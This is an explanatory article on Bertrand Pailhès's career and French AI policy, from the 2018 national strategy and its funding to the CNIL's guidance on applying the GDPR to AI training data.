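# Bertrand Pailhès and French AI policy: the national strategy and the CNIL

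## Before 2018: Pailhès's career and the origins of the French AI strategy

Bertrand Pailhès is a French engineer and civil servant. From July 2018 to November 2019 he was national coordinator of France's artificial intelligence strategy. His job was to get the ministries to carry out the plan President Emmanuel Macron had announced in March 2018. He then spent nearly five years as director of technology and innovation at the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the independent authority that enforces data protection law in France.

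Pailhès's career matters to AI policy mainly because he moved from coordinating the national AI strategy to working at the CNIL. As coordinator, he had to get more AI built and used. The CNIL is a regulator that can order a company or a ministry to stop using personal data. Before either job, he had worked on a 2016 law that made public bodies explain their algorithms. He was an official throughout, and ministers or CNIL commissioners had the final say, so a decision by the government or the CNIL is not by itself evidence of what he thought.

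### Training and posts

Pailhès studied engineering at Télécom ParisTech and graduated from Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science where many senior officials train. He belongs to the Corps des mines, a body of state engineers who hold many of the technical posts in French government. According to the speaker profile *Bertrand Pailhés* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, his early employers were the telecoms regulator ARCEP and the CNIL, where he worked on technological expertise. The profile gives no dates for either job.

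| From | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 2013 | ARCEP and the CNIL |
| 2013 | Staff of Fleur Pellerin, minister for the digital economy |
| 2015 | Chief of staff to Axelle Lemaire, secretary of state for digital affairs |
| July 2018 | National coordinator of the AI strategy |
| November 2019 | Director of technology and innovation, CNIL |
| September 2024 | Director at the mapping institute IGN |

A French minister has a *cabinet*, a small personal staff separate from the permanent administration that usually leaves with the minister. Pailhès joined Pellerin's cabinet as an adviser and ran Lemaire's. The profile does not cover what he did between leaving Lemaire's cabinet and July 2018.

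Bertrand Pailhès became national AI coordinator in July 2018, according to his IAPP biography. Télécom Paris reported the appointment on 25 September in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès (diplômé Télécom et Mines)* (2018), so he probably started work before it was publicised. He was still in post on 26 September 2019, when parliament's office for science and technology questioned him (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). The IAPP biography and another from the privacy conference CPDP both say he joined the CNIL that November, so "2018–2020" is wrong for his time as coordinator. The error may come from the appointment of his successor, Renaud Vedel, which the French Prime Minister's office announced only on 9 March 2020, some four months after Pailhès had left (*Nomination de M. Renaud VEDEL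 comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2020).

Pailhès left the CNIL in 2024 for the Institut national de l'information géographique et forestière (IGN), the state institute that maps France and surveys its forests. On 20 September 2024, IGN's director general, Sébastien Soriano, told the board that the institute had just recruited Pailhès to run a new directorate for processing data and turning them into maps. The minutes, which the board approved in IGN's *Délibération du conseil d'administration du 29 novembre 2024* (2024), list wider automation through AI as one aim of the reorganisation, so his job still involved AI, now as a user. He was still at IGN in 2026, when its *Décision n° 2026-439* (2026) gave him signing powers as director of data, maps, forest and territories.

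Michel Combot took over at the CNIL on 1 October 2024. He was a veteran of the telecoms industry and its regulators, and came from Numeum, the trade body of French digital companies (CNIL, 2024). Combot left to head the national radio frequency agency, and Rémi Stefanini replaced him on 15 April 2026, as MLex reported in *Stefanini appointed as new AI and tech director at French privacy watchdog* (2026).

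### The CNIL and the GDPR

Parliament created the CNIL in 1978, after a public row over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. Eighteen commissioners, including members of parliament and senior judges, adopt its opinions and recommendations. A smaller panel of commissioners, which the CNIL's president does not chair, decides on fines. Directors such as Pailhès manage the staff who prepare this work, but do not vote themselves.

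The CNIL advises both the government, which consults it on draft laws and decrees that involve personal data, and companies, which look to its published guidance. It also carries out inspections, which can involve visiting an office, testing a website or demanding documents, and it can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to an order to stop or a fine. These roles conflict slightly, because the CNIL might later fine an organisation that asks it for help. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, presented support and sanctions to the Assemblée nationale as parts of one policy. She described new support programmes, including a "sandbox" for selected projects, alongside an effort to make sanctions dissuasive and proportionate.

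The organisation chart in CNIL (2025) shows one directorate for legal support, another for investigations and sanctions, and a third for technologies, innovation and artificial intelligence. Pailhès led the third when it had a shorter name. Its main task is to supply technical expertise to the rest of the CNIL, and in 2024 it had around fifty staff, including those in an AI department created in 2023. It also contains the technological expertise department, so when Pailhès returned to the CNIL in 2019, he managed the kind of work he had once done there himself.

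Most of what the CNIL enforces comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name or a phone's location history. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, a contract, a public task or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. They must set a purpose in advance, collect only the data it requires, keep the data secure and delete them when the purpose is over. People can ask to see their data and to have them corrected or, in many cases, erased. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

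Developers usually want a great many examples to train an AI model, and they often find uses for data that nobody had in mind when collecting it. The GDPR doesn't forbid this, but it requires developers to justify it.

### The Digital Republic Act

Two years before the GDPR took effect, Pailhès was working on a French law that dealt directly with algorithms, the Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016. The Act also covered subjects including open data and the CNIL's powers, and it raised the authority's maximum fine from 150,000 euros to 3 million. Its rules on algorithms address the common case in which a public body uses software to calculate someone's tax bill or benefit and gives them the result without the reasoning.

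Under the Act, the decision must carry an explicit notice that an algorithm played a part in it. If the person asks, the public body has to explain the rules the algorithm follows and the main features of how it applied them. A decree of March 2017 filled in what that means:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed, and where they came from;
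- the parameters and, where relevant, the weight each had in this person's case;
- the operations the software carried out.

All but the smallest public bodies must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use to make individual decisions, even if no one requests them. The Act added source code to the administrative documents that anyone can request. Legally protected secrets, such as those concerning national security, remain exempt from these requirements.

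These duties bind the state and other public bodies, not private companies. They also rest on the assumption that someone in the administration can say what the rules are. That's reasonable for a benefits formula written line by line, but it may not be for a system that has learned patterns from past cases, because even its engineers can struggle to say why it gave a particular answer. France's Constitutional Council therefore ruled in June 2018 that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

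According to his CPDP biography, Pailhès "led the adoption" of the Act, while according to the IAPP's he worked on it. The IAPP's wording is safer, since a chief of staff negotiates and coordinates on a minister's behalf, but parliament adopts the law. Neither biography connects him with any particular article, so the Act's rules on algorithms can't be taken as a statement of his views.

### The Villani report

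In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to propose an AI strategy for France and Europe within six months. The sources Villani thanked included *France IA*, a report that Lemaire had initiated, and the CNIL's work on the ethics of algorithms.

Villani argued that France had excellent researchers but was losing them. Private companies, many of them foreign, were hiring scientists away from public laboratories every week, and French industry was slow to turn research into products. A handful of very large companies held most of the data. Villani wrote that France and Europe already looked in many respects like "digital colonies". He thought they needed a model of their own, though not necessarily a European Google. He wanted the state to concentrate on health, the environment, transport and defence, where it already had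 a large role and Europe had some strengths.

He proposed a network of interdisciplinary research institutes, the 3IA institutes, with far less paperwork and better pay. He thought salaries at the start of a research career should at least double. He also asked for a supercomputer for AI research, and for France to triple the number of people it trains in AI within three years.

Data came first in Villani's report. He treated European privacy standards as an asset and hoped that citizens would use their new GDPR right to move their data between services to share it with public bodies. But he also advised the state to design its data stores for later uses, such as AI, that nobody could yet foresee, and to consider collecting data with no immediate use. This advice is harmless for weather records, but for personal data it is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that the purpose be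 fixed in advance.

Villani's proposed "innovation sandboxes" show a similar tension. They would have offered temporary relief from some rules, help in meeting the others, and a chance to test products in real conditions. Regulators such as the CNIL would have had three months to answer an application, which would be considered approved if they had not replied by then. The CNIL later used the name for a programme centred on legal and technical help, which is much less than Villani proposed.

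On ethics, Villani wrote about everyday algorithms that can discriminate, and set aside what he called speculative talk of existential threats. He wanted a national ethics committee and a corps of sworn public experts with the power to audit AI systems. Developers would also have to assess the risk of discrimination in advance, on the model of the privacy assessments the GDPR requires for some uses of data. These proposals went further than the Digital Republic Act, which gives a person an explanation of a decision. An auditor could test the system itself, including a private company's, and find a bias that no single explanation would reveal.

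### The announcement of March 2018 and the call for a coordinator

Macron presented the national strategy, AI for Humanity, at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. The research ministry, MESRI, put public funding at 1.5 billion euros over the presidential term. The French government's *2ème Comité interministériel de la transformation publique* (2018) listed four lines of action: support for companies and researchers, the opening of data, concrete projects and a debate on ethics. Macron argued that France had to choose now. Pailhès later opened his slides on the strategy, DINSIC's *Intelligence artificielle*, with a passage from the speech in which the president insists that the AI revolution is already happening, not 50 or 60 years away.

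No ministry was the obvious owner of the plan, because research, the economy and public service reform each made up a large part of it and answered to different ministers. Villani had anticipated this problem. He wrote that ministries were at very different stages with AI. Customs already used machine learning to detect fraud in import declarations, while other parts of the state lacked people who could judge whether the technology was useful to them. The changes would also take years, and someone had to keep pushing for them.

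Villani asked for a coordinator to work across the ministries, under the minister for digital affairs, and pointed to the Office for AI that the British government had just announced. The coordinator would run a network of contacts in every ministry day to day and link government with business. DINSIC, the state's central digital directorate, would provide technical support. Villani wanted it to host a shared team of about thirty AI specialists to advise administrations and build prototypes.

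He did not propose giving the coordinator a budget or the power to overrule a ministry, so the coordinator would have to work by persuasion. DINSIC itself could veto state computing projects that cost more than 9 million euros.

The government followed this design fairly closely. Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, who had backed Villani's mission from the start, appointed Pailhès and placed the post at DINSIC. Parts of the strategy were already under way. On 14 June 2018, weeks before Pailhès started, the government had invited public bodies to suggest uses for AI in their own work, and it received 52 applications.

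## 2018–2019: coordinating "AI for Humanity" at home and abroad

Pailhès gave his fullest account of the coordinator's job to OPECST, parliament's office for science and technology, on 26 September 2019, eighteen months into the strategy and about two months before he left. Villani, the office's first vice-president, asked most of the questions. The Assemblée nationale's transcript is the best evidence of how Pailhès saw his work, but he was reporting on himself. The Cour des comptes, the state's auditor, checked the strategy's spending and results six years later in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

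### How the coordination worked

Five parts of government did most of the work: research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public services. Each had a team of five to ten people working on AI. Pailhès kept these teams in touch with each other, checked that they did what the government had announced, and helped when an action needed long preparation. Once a project was running, he left it to the ministry and mainly tried to stop ministries from working against each other.

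Pailhès tracked all this in a colour-coded Excel table with a little over sixty rows. He told the hearing that he did not want to build a huge administrative machine for producing reports. Some administrations started AI projects without telling him, and he did not directly follow what customs was doing with its data, so he thought real spending might exceed his totals.

The coordinator was responsible for the "orphans", subjects that no ministry owned. The main one was ethics, since, as he pointed out, France has no ministry of ethics. Another was monitoring the strategy as a whole.

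One of Pailhès's first goals was a policy that would outlast the fashion for AI and changes in political priorities. Funders had abandoned AI before, when it failed to produce the promised results. The president strongly supported the plan, but Pailhès wanted the administration to carry it out whatever happened in ministers' private offices.

The Cour des comptes found the arrangement complicated. More than twenty bodies helped coordinate, steer or deliver the first phase, and their roles were not always spelled out. The armed forces ministry ran the defence part on its own, so Pailhès had little control over about a quarter of the budget he presented. In March 2020 the government moved the coordinator's post to the economy ministry to bring it closer to industry. The coordinator's team has remained tiny, with essentially one deputy.

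### Two aims, and the foreign laboratories

Pailhès said the plan had two main aims. The first was to keep in France the value that AI creates. He saw AI as a new stage of the digital revolution, in which new companies take value from established ones. France had world leaders in retail, energy, banking and insurance, though not in technology, and he expected these groups to create a great deal of value by using AI in their own operations.

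The second aim was to defend a European ethical model. He thought political influences from Asia and commercial ones from North America were shaping AI, and that Europe had to assert its own approach. He added that China had recently adopted ethical principles too, so Europeans ought to think about what set them apart. He also named two lesser aims: avoiding dependence on foreign technology in strategic uses, and improving people's living and working conditions.

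France welcomed foreign laboratories, which seems at odds with the first aim. Facebook had opened a research centre in the country in 2015, and Google, DeepMind and Samsung followed in 2018, according to a list published by the Assemblée nationale. Pailhès accepted that such companies had hired away many French researchers. But he preferred that they hire in Paris than that the researchers leave for California, New York or London, because someone who stayed might in five years found a start-up, return to public research or teach.

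This argument works only for researchers who would otherwise have emigrated, not for those who would have stayed in a public laboratory, and Pailhès had no figures on how many of each there were. He thought the losses were smaller than in March 2018, but conceded that the fanfare around DeepMind's arrival may have made the government look as if it were undermining what it depended on. Villani asked whether a new law that let public researchers work half-time for a company had slowed the departures, but Pailhès had no estimate. He thought the main answer was a stronger public research programme.

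He was right that the laboratories would come. By 2025 France hosted more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country, according to the Cour des comptes. But France's efforts to attract individual researchers from abroad fell short, which some of those involved blamed on low salaries.

### Where the 1.5 billion euros went

Pailhès put total public funding for 2018–2022 at 1.5 billion euros and contrasted it with the 13.5 billion dollars that, according to a press estimate, the Chinese government was investing over three years. The table compares his breakdown with the auditors' figures for what the state planned and what it finally committed, in millions of euros.

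| Area | Pailhès in 2019 | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | about 700 | 573 | 588 |
| Defence and security | about 400 | 410 | 366 |
| Economy | about 290 | 390 | 114 |
| Public services and data, including health | about 150 | 154 | 204 |
| Total | about 1,500 | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The main difference between Pailhès's figures and the auditors' planned amounts is that he put roughly 100 million euros more under research and 100 million less under the economy. The two areas together make up 63% of the total both in the percentages on his DINSIC slides and in the auditors' figures, so officials probably filed the same money under different headings.

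The state later committed 255 million euros less than planned, and the economy's share fell by over two thirds. Funding for research proper rose from 445 to 588 million, while the 128 million planned for higher education below doctoral level was never committed. This made the plan even more focused on research than Pailhès had described. He had defended that priority in the October newsletter of the Programme National de Recherche en IA (2019), arguing that a radical scientific idea in AI can reach production within three or four years.

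Even these figures are approximate. The responsible administrations had great difficulty reconstructing their spending for the Cour des comptes, because the government had paid for the first phase out of many existing funds and nobody had kept a full account. Pailhès's tracking table could show whether an action had started, but evidently not what it had cost. He had hoped that private partners would bring the total for research and talent to just over 1 billion euros, but the auditors could not establish a reliable figure for private money.

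### Institutes, doctorates and a supercomputer

The four 3IA institutes were the centrepiece of the research programme. A jury of about a dozen international researchers had chosen Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and then reviewed their "chairs", each of which funds one researcher's work. Pailhès expected 120 to 130 chairs in the institutes and about forty elsewhere. He acknowledged that a chair was worth between 250,000 and 1 million euros, whereas the best-known researchers in the United States or Canada could expect 5 to 20 million.

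Villani asked about Paris-Saclay, one of the country's strongest centres, which had failed to win an institute. Pailhès knew of no plans for a second round, but said Saclay would belong to the wider research network. The Cour des comptes later criticised the selection because the jury had given more weight to the projects as written than to the strength of the universities behind them.

The institutes were also slow to start. Pailhès said in 2019 that they were beginning to take shape, but the state signed their agreements only in the summer of 2020, and they did not really begin operating until 2021. They then grew quickly to 150 chairs, 8% of them international. Inria, the national computer science institute that coordinated the research programme, estimated that the institutes had funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers over four years.

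The goal was to double the number of new AI PhDs from 250 to 500 a year. The Programme National de Recherche en IA planned to co-fund 200 contracts through universities and another 100 with companies. Thirty institutions applied and requested a total of 457 contracts. The auditors counted about 300 doctoral contracts and about 100 theses with companies. Those totals cover the whole phase, so we can't tell from them whether the yearly number doubled.

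Testing of the Jean Zay supercomputer at Saclay had just finished when Pailhès spoke. It had more than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and from 1 October 2019 researchers could use it free of charge at any hour through a simpler procedure (Programme National de Recherche en IA, December newsletter, 2019). It ran at 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second, compared with 200 for Summit in the United States and 25 for Piz Daint in Switzerland. Extensions raised its speed to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but after each one researchers still asked for more than the machine could supply.

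The Cour des comptes credited all this with keeping France from falling behind in research. France was less successful at turning research into products. The French-backed BigScience project built Bloom, a language model about as good as GPT-3, but nobody assembled the companies and money to develop it into anything like ChatGPT, which was a clear failure on the first of Pailhès's two aims.

### What Pailhès said was missing

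Pailhès volunteered several of the plan's weaknesses. The government wanted to double the number of AI students but could not count them, because universities are autonomous. He could report only that the number of master's programmes in AI had grown from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018. Students wanted to study AI. He had heard that at one Paris engineering school everyone chose AI or big data in the final year, which made it hard to fill courses on energy or water. But he could not say whether the growth was enough for employers. Work on retraining people already in jobs was still at the diagnosis stage.

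Pailhès distinguished between checking that an action had started, which he could already do, and measuring whether it had any effect, which he was trying to make possible. This was feasible for research, because publications and researchers are fairly easy to track. In other areas, he hoped to rely on European and OECD monitoring. He could not give a figure for total public and private investment in AI in France.

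The environment, one of Villani's four priority sectors, had scattered projects, such as using AI to measure how much land was being built over. The ministry had a data strategy but had not presented it. Pailhès said the government had "no major instrument" for spreading AI to ordinary firms.

Villani closed the hearing by saying everything was moving but at uneven speeds. He noted that officials tracked budgets, projects and institutions well but had no comparable numbers on people. He also thought Pailhès had measured France too much against its own plan, since France could meet all its targets and still fall behind if China and the United States were advancing much faster.

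Macron took up the point about people within weeks, on 30 October 2019, when he made training the first priority for the next stage of the strategy. He promised to double the number of master's programmes again and to teach 1% of the population the basics of AI, as the Programme National de Recherche en IA reported. Yet the state ended up committing nothing to training in the first phase, apart from what the 3IA institutes offered themselves.

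Measurement did not improve either. The Cour des comptes found that officials gradually stopped updating their indicators, and that new ones arrived only in 2024. Support for companies also remained limited. In one scheme, "Challenges IA", large organisations set problems for AI developers to solve, but adopted the solutions in only about one case in ten. Pailhès had identified the right problems in 2019, but could only point them out to ministries.

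### An "IPCC for AI"

Pailhès said the Global Partnership on AI took up more of his time than any of his other work on ethics. He called it an IPCC for AI, after the UN panel that assesses climate research for governments. It would provide independent expertise from around the world to inform public debate and the direction of the technology.

Canada and France had launched the idea in a joint statement in June 2018. According to Pailhès, they reached an agreement at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, with the support of the G7's members. This slightly overstates the support. Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's work on science and technology at the time, later wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that the United States had held out. A French government communiqué had announced that the group would officially launch at Biarritz, but it did not launch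 there.

The next step was the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. Pailhès had told parliament to expect 300 leading scientists, and about 400 people came. They discussed data governance, the future of work and the delegation of decisions to machines. Macron announced that Inria would run a French centre of expertise for the partnership. Geist (2019), in *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, complained that the invitation-only event excluded the wider world despite being called "global".

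Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported that Japan's vice minister for innovation policy said in November that his country had not joined the talks because the idea was still unclear. An interviewee in CNRS Le journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* said that the IPCC had inspired the partnership but that the new body would work differently.

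Pailhès had moved to the CNIL by the time the partnership began. The G7 agreed to it in May 2020 and fifteen founding members launched it later that year, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The United States had now joined, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The founders dropped the original name, International Panel on AI, because the Trump administration wanted no association with climate change.

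Wyckoff's account in Brookings suggests that the IPCC idea failed for fairly mundane reasons. Centres in Paris and Montreal organised all the substantive work, so other members felt that France and Canada were in charge. Governments found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, and staff kept leaving because funding was uncertain. Experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, as Pailhès's comparison would suggest, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy and that the experts should supply practical tools. Wyckoff was praising a merger with his old organisation, so he had an interest here, but he also credited the partnership with growing from 15 members to 29.

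That merger came in July 2024, when the partnership joined the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept the partnership's name and the centres in Paris and Montreal, along with one in Tokyo, and started with 44 countries (OECD (2024)). It now has 46 countries and the European Union, all taking part on an equal footing, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The partnership has lasted, but not as the independent institution that France had planned to lead with Canada.

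At home, Pailhès was preparing a pilot ethics committee under the CCNE, France's national advisory committee on ethics, which was used to questions of health and research. The pilot was to run for eighteen months and start with self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and chatbots. To explain the difficulty, he described two seminars he had attended that Monday, one with carmakers and one with the health authority, which had almost nobody in common. AI scientists were central to both subjects, but he did not think they should decide the ethics. He wanted to see how the pilot went before deciding the form of a permanent body.

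### The Health Data Hub and its host

The Health Data Hub was the strategy's main attempt to open up public data. France has records covering the care of almost its whole population, but researchers struggled to access them. Pailhès reported that the project had about 80 million euros and would have its own legal body within weeks. It had picked pilot projects before writing general rules, so that it could base the rules on experience. His favourite came from the company Vidal, which wanted to use health insurance data to make doctors' warnings about drug interactions match the real risk to patients.

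Senators and deputies worried about trust. Pailhès answered that good rules, properly enforced, make people more willing to share data. He also said the Hub would have "hosting under public control", so that the state would control the whole infrastructure and all access to it.

According to the Health Data Hub's *Présentation de l'étude de réversibilité* (2019), the project team compared eleven hosts and chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in February 2019, seven months before the hearing. The French company OVH could not offer graphics processors in an environment certified for health data, and the state had no existing contract through which to buy from it. Setting up on OVH would have cost 2.2 million euros and taken twelve months, compared with 0.9 million euros and six months for Azure. OVH would then have cost about 275,000 euros less to run every six months. The team was justifying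 its own decision, but Pailhès also told parliament that OVH could not yet match Microsoft, Google or Amazon for AI.

Pailhès may have meant by "public control" that a public body would decide who could use the data, which was true. But the state would not control the whole infrastructure, which belonged to Microsoft. He may not have known this. The team had held a workshop with DINSIC, where he worked, but he warned the hearing that ministries did not always keep him up to date.

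The choice caused a long dispute, partly because the state had made it without a competitive tender. In March 2021 the anti-corruption association Anticor took the matter to the financial prosecutor, according to a question published by the Assemblée nationale. The larger objection was that American law might oblige Microsoft to hand over French health records. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that it could not entirely rule out such a request and required special precautions under the CNIL's supervision. The government promised to move the data to a European host within two years but missed the deadline.

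PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the CNIL declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of American law. According to the Cour des comptes, however, the government withdrew its request for a copy of the main databases in January 2022 because it expected the CNIL to refuse. The CNIL did not object to Microsoft in every case. The member of parliament Aurélien Lopez-Liguori protested that it had accepted the company as host for health insurance data on 21 December 2023. These were the CNIL's positions, not statements by Pailhès, who was a director there at the time.

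The dispute left the Hub without its own copy of the main database, so it depended on the national health insurance fund to extract data for each project. Approval and extraction together could take more than six months. The Cour des comptes thought the government had fixated on where the data was stored. In the court's view, the government had never properly weighed the risk of American access against the medical benefits of using the records, or asked why other sensitive data could be stored on foreign clouds.

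Parliament has since passed a law requiring the Hub to move by the end of 2026 to a host with SecNumCloud, the state's highest security label for cloud services, according to Mondaq. On 23 April 2026 the Hub chose Scaleway, a private French company, after testing bidders against more than 350 technical requirements. It expected to manage its own copy of the main database between late 2026 and early 2027, according to the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is called in French. Scaleway was still working towards the security label when it won, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*.

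## 2019–2024: data protection and AI at the CNIL

Two months before he moved to the CNIL, Pailhès told parliament why he thought data protection law could help AI. Senator Stéphane Piednoir had asked him how the state could persuade a reluctant public to hand over data in bulk. Piednoir cited Linky, the smart electricity meter that some French households had resisted, even though he thought its readings revealed very little. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Pailhès answered that Europe's strategy was to build trust through regulation. He said the GDPR raised many questions but fundamentally encouraged people to have rules and apply them. He argued that the market on its own would feed the distrust Piednoir had described, and that people would share their data more easily once they felt it was really protected.

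He then raised the main difficulty with this argument, the "privacy paradox". People say they worry about their data but give them away for a free service. If so, distrust doesn't limit the supply of data, at least for a social network or a search engine. The argument works better for health records or meter readings, where people get nothing obvious in return and may refuse to cooperate.

Pailhès gave no evidence that enforcement makes people share more, and such evidence would be hard to find. According to Denis, complaints to the CNIL rose from 7,300 in 2016 to 16,000 in 2023, but people may have trusted the regulator more or simply had more to complain about.

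He also said that the AI law the incoming European Commission had just promised would require legislators to balance the wish for a European standard against the competitiveness of European companies. He called this a fairly classic problem in digital regulation.

Few statements by Pailhès are easy to find from his years as a CNIL director. The IAPP lists him as a speaker on "Building Privacy Technology into Your Programme" in 2022 and "AI Beyond Privacy: Solving the Governance Dilemma" in 2023, but these titles show only the topics he was asked to discuss. The CNIL's publications on AI from this period are evidence of the institution's positions and his staff's work, and shouldn't be read as his personal opinions.

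### The AI department and the action plan

On 26 January 2023 the CNIL announced an AI department of five people, including lawyers and engineers, within Pailhès's directorate. CNIL (2023) gave it four main tasks:

- to help the CNIL, professionals and the public understand AI systems;
- to strengthen the CNIL's ability to identify and prevent privacy risks;
- to prepare for the EU's AI regulation, then under negotiation;
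- to develop contacts with researchers, start-ups and other companies.

The department would also help investigate complaints and work with the legal directorate on guidance. The CNIL's announcement mentioned that Pailhès had coordinated the national AI strategy, so the CNIL presumably saw his background as an asset. The announcement also cited a 2022 study by the Conseil d'État, which had recommended giving the CNIL more resources and a role in supervising AI, but it did not say who had proposed the department.

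The CNIL ran a public debate on algorithms in 2017, and in April 2022 it published introductory material on AI and a self-assessment guide for organisations using it. In 2023 it added a permanent AI team and a programme on the databases that developers use for training. Many organisations had been asking whether they could lawfully build such databases.

The CNIL left the use of finished systems and the trained models themselves out of this programme, and planned to deal with the models separately. ChatGPT had then been public for less than two months. The omission of models soon mattered a great deal, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them in its output to other people.

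On 16 May 2023 the CNIL published a broader, four-part plan. The regulator would study how AI systems work and affect people, guide developers, support French and European innovators, and audit systems. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) listed many open questions, including whether developers could copy public web pages and what happened to the text people typed into a chatbot. The CNIL chose to focus that year's inspections on augmented cameras, fraud-detection algorithms, and complaints about generative AI.

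Several of those complaints were about OpenAI, and the CNIL had already opened an investigation. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU usually deals with one lead authority. According to slides by Vallet (2023), the head of the AI department, this "one-stop shop" did not apply to ChatGPT. National authorities could therefore act separately, and they formed a taskforce to keep their analyses consistent. The CNIL was investigating a company over the training and use of a model while acknowledging that it still had to clarify how the law applied to both.

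### Where AI training strains the GDPR

The CNIL published its first full set of recommendations in April 2024, while Pailhès was still a director. Leautier and Artola (2024), an engineer and a lawyer at the authority, presented the eight how-to sheets in a webinar that month. They explained that the GDPR's principles are general because they have to cover a very wide range of technologies. Someone therefore has to work out what each principle means for AI.

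The rule on setting a purpose in advance is simple enough to follow for software that looks for tumours in scans. But a large language model can write a letter, translate a contract or summarise a medical file, and its developer can't list every use in advance. The CNIL therefore lets the developer define the purpose by the type of model and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. A company could say that it is developing a language model to answer questions, translate and summarise text, but it is not enough to say that it is developing generative AI.

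This is fairly generous to developers. It is hard to tell from a list of capabilities who will eventually use the model, or for what decisions.

Data minimisation, which limits developers to collecting the data they need, is also hard to apply because more data often improves a model and it is difficult to know beforehand which examples will matter. The CNIL accepts very large training sets but expects developers to select and clean the data and to remove personal information they can do without. It also recommends small pilot studies to test whether developers' choices make sense.

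The limit on retention raises a similar problem, because a developer may want to keep a training set for years, for example to find out why a model discriminates against some group. The CNIL permits long retention if the developer keeps the data secure and can justify keeping it with more than the hope that it will be useful one day.

The most difficult questions concern people's rights over a model already trained on their data. A trained model is a huge collection of numbers, with no separate file for each person. If a woman asks a developer to erase her data, the developer can delete her record from the training set, but the model may still be able to reproduce it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which can be extremely expensive.

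The CNIL addressed this in February 2025, after Pailhès had left. Its *AI and GDPR* (2025) allows a developer who cannot contact people individually to publish a general notice instead. Cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request about the model itself. The CNIL also asked developers to try to make their models anonymous and to prevent them from revealing personal data.

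The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer has to show that the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant. The CNIL later published guidance on how to do this analysis. MLex reported that the CNIL suggested "robust filters" around a model as one way to avoid processing personal data when people use it.

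Filters are much cheaper than retraining, but they leave the memorised data in the model. Someone who bypasses the filter, or obtains a copy of the model without it, may still extract the data. The CNIL has started developing PANAME, a tool for testing this kind of leakage, with partners including the state cybersecurity agency ANSSI. In 2025 the CNIL also announced work on open-source models and on how the GDPR divides responsibility between a model's designer and the companies that reuse it.

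### The legitimate interest test

Suppose a company wants to train a French-language chatbot on public web pages, including blogs and discussion forums. Many of these pages contain the names and opinions of real people, or stories about them. The company has no contract with these people and usually no practical way to ask for their consent. It will probably rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that requires it to meet three conditions.

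The interest must be legitimate. Developing a product to sell can qualify, provided the product is lawful and the company describes its interest clearly.

The company must also need the data. If it could do the job about as well with anonymised text, or with far fewer pages, it should. A general chatbot needs a lot of varied writing, so the company can reasonably justify collecting text widely, but it would struggle to justify keeping bank details or home addresses, because they don't help a chatbot write good French.

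Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the effects on people, taking account of what they could reasonably expect. Someone who writes a public blog about economics expects strangers to read it and perhaps quote it. Someone who described an illness on a patients' forum ten years ago probably does not expect a chatbot to learn from it. The company can tip the balance by reducing the risk, and in June 2025 the CNIL set out what it expects from anyone who collects data this way. Developers should:

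- define precise criteria for collection in advance;
- filter out categories of data they don't need, and delete any that they collect anyway;
- leave out sites that clearly oppose automated collection, for instance through a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for such programs.

The CNIL also recommended excluding sites that contain a lot of sensitive information and letting people object before training begins. An objection is much easier to respect while the data are still in a database.

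With these precautions, the company would have a good chance of passing the test for the economics blog. But the patients' forum contains health data, which the GDPR prohibits using unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so the company should leave the forum out, however useful its text might be.

Search engines also copy large parts of the web without asking everyone who appears on it. In his 2023 slides, Vallet considered whether building the models behind chatbots is like building an index of websites, and noted that the comparison works only up to a point because the models have so many uses. While a search engine sends people to a page, a chatbot can combine details about someone from several pages, or invent new ones, and the reader may never see where they came from.

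### Objections to the guidance

Industry wanted more certainty. According to CNIL (2025), many respondents to the consultation on legitimate interest asked for clarifications or further examples to make the advice more specific and easier to apply. The CNIL revised its sheets and answered the most common concerns.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, made a more basic objection in its *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)* (2024), arguing that data protection has to be weighed against other rights and that regulators need to evolve. The GDPR's preamble states that data protection is not an absolute right, so the dispute is over how much weight it should have when a company wants to build something useful.

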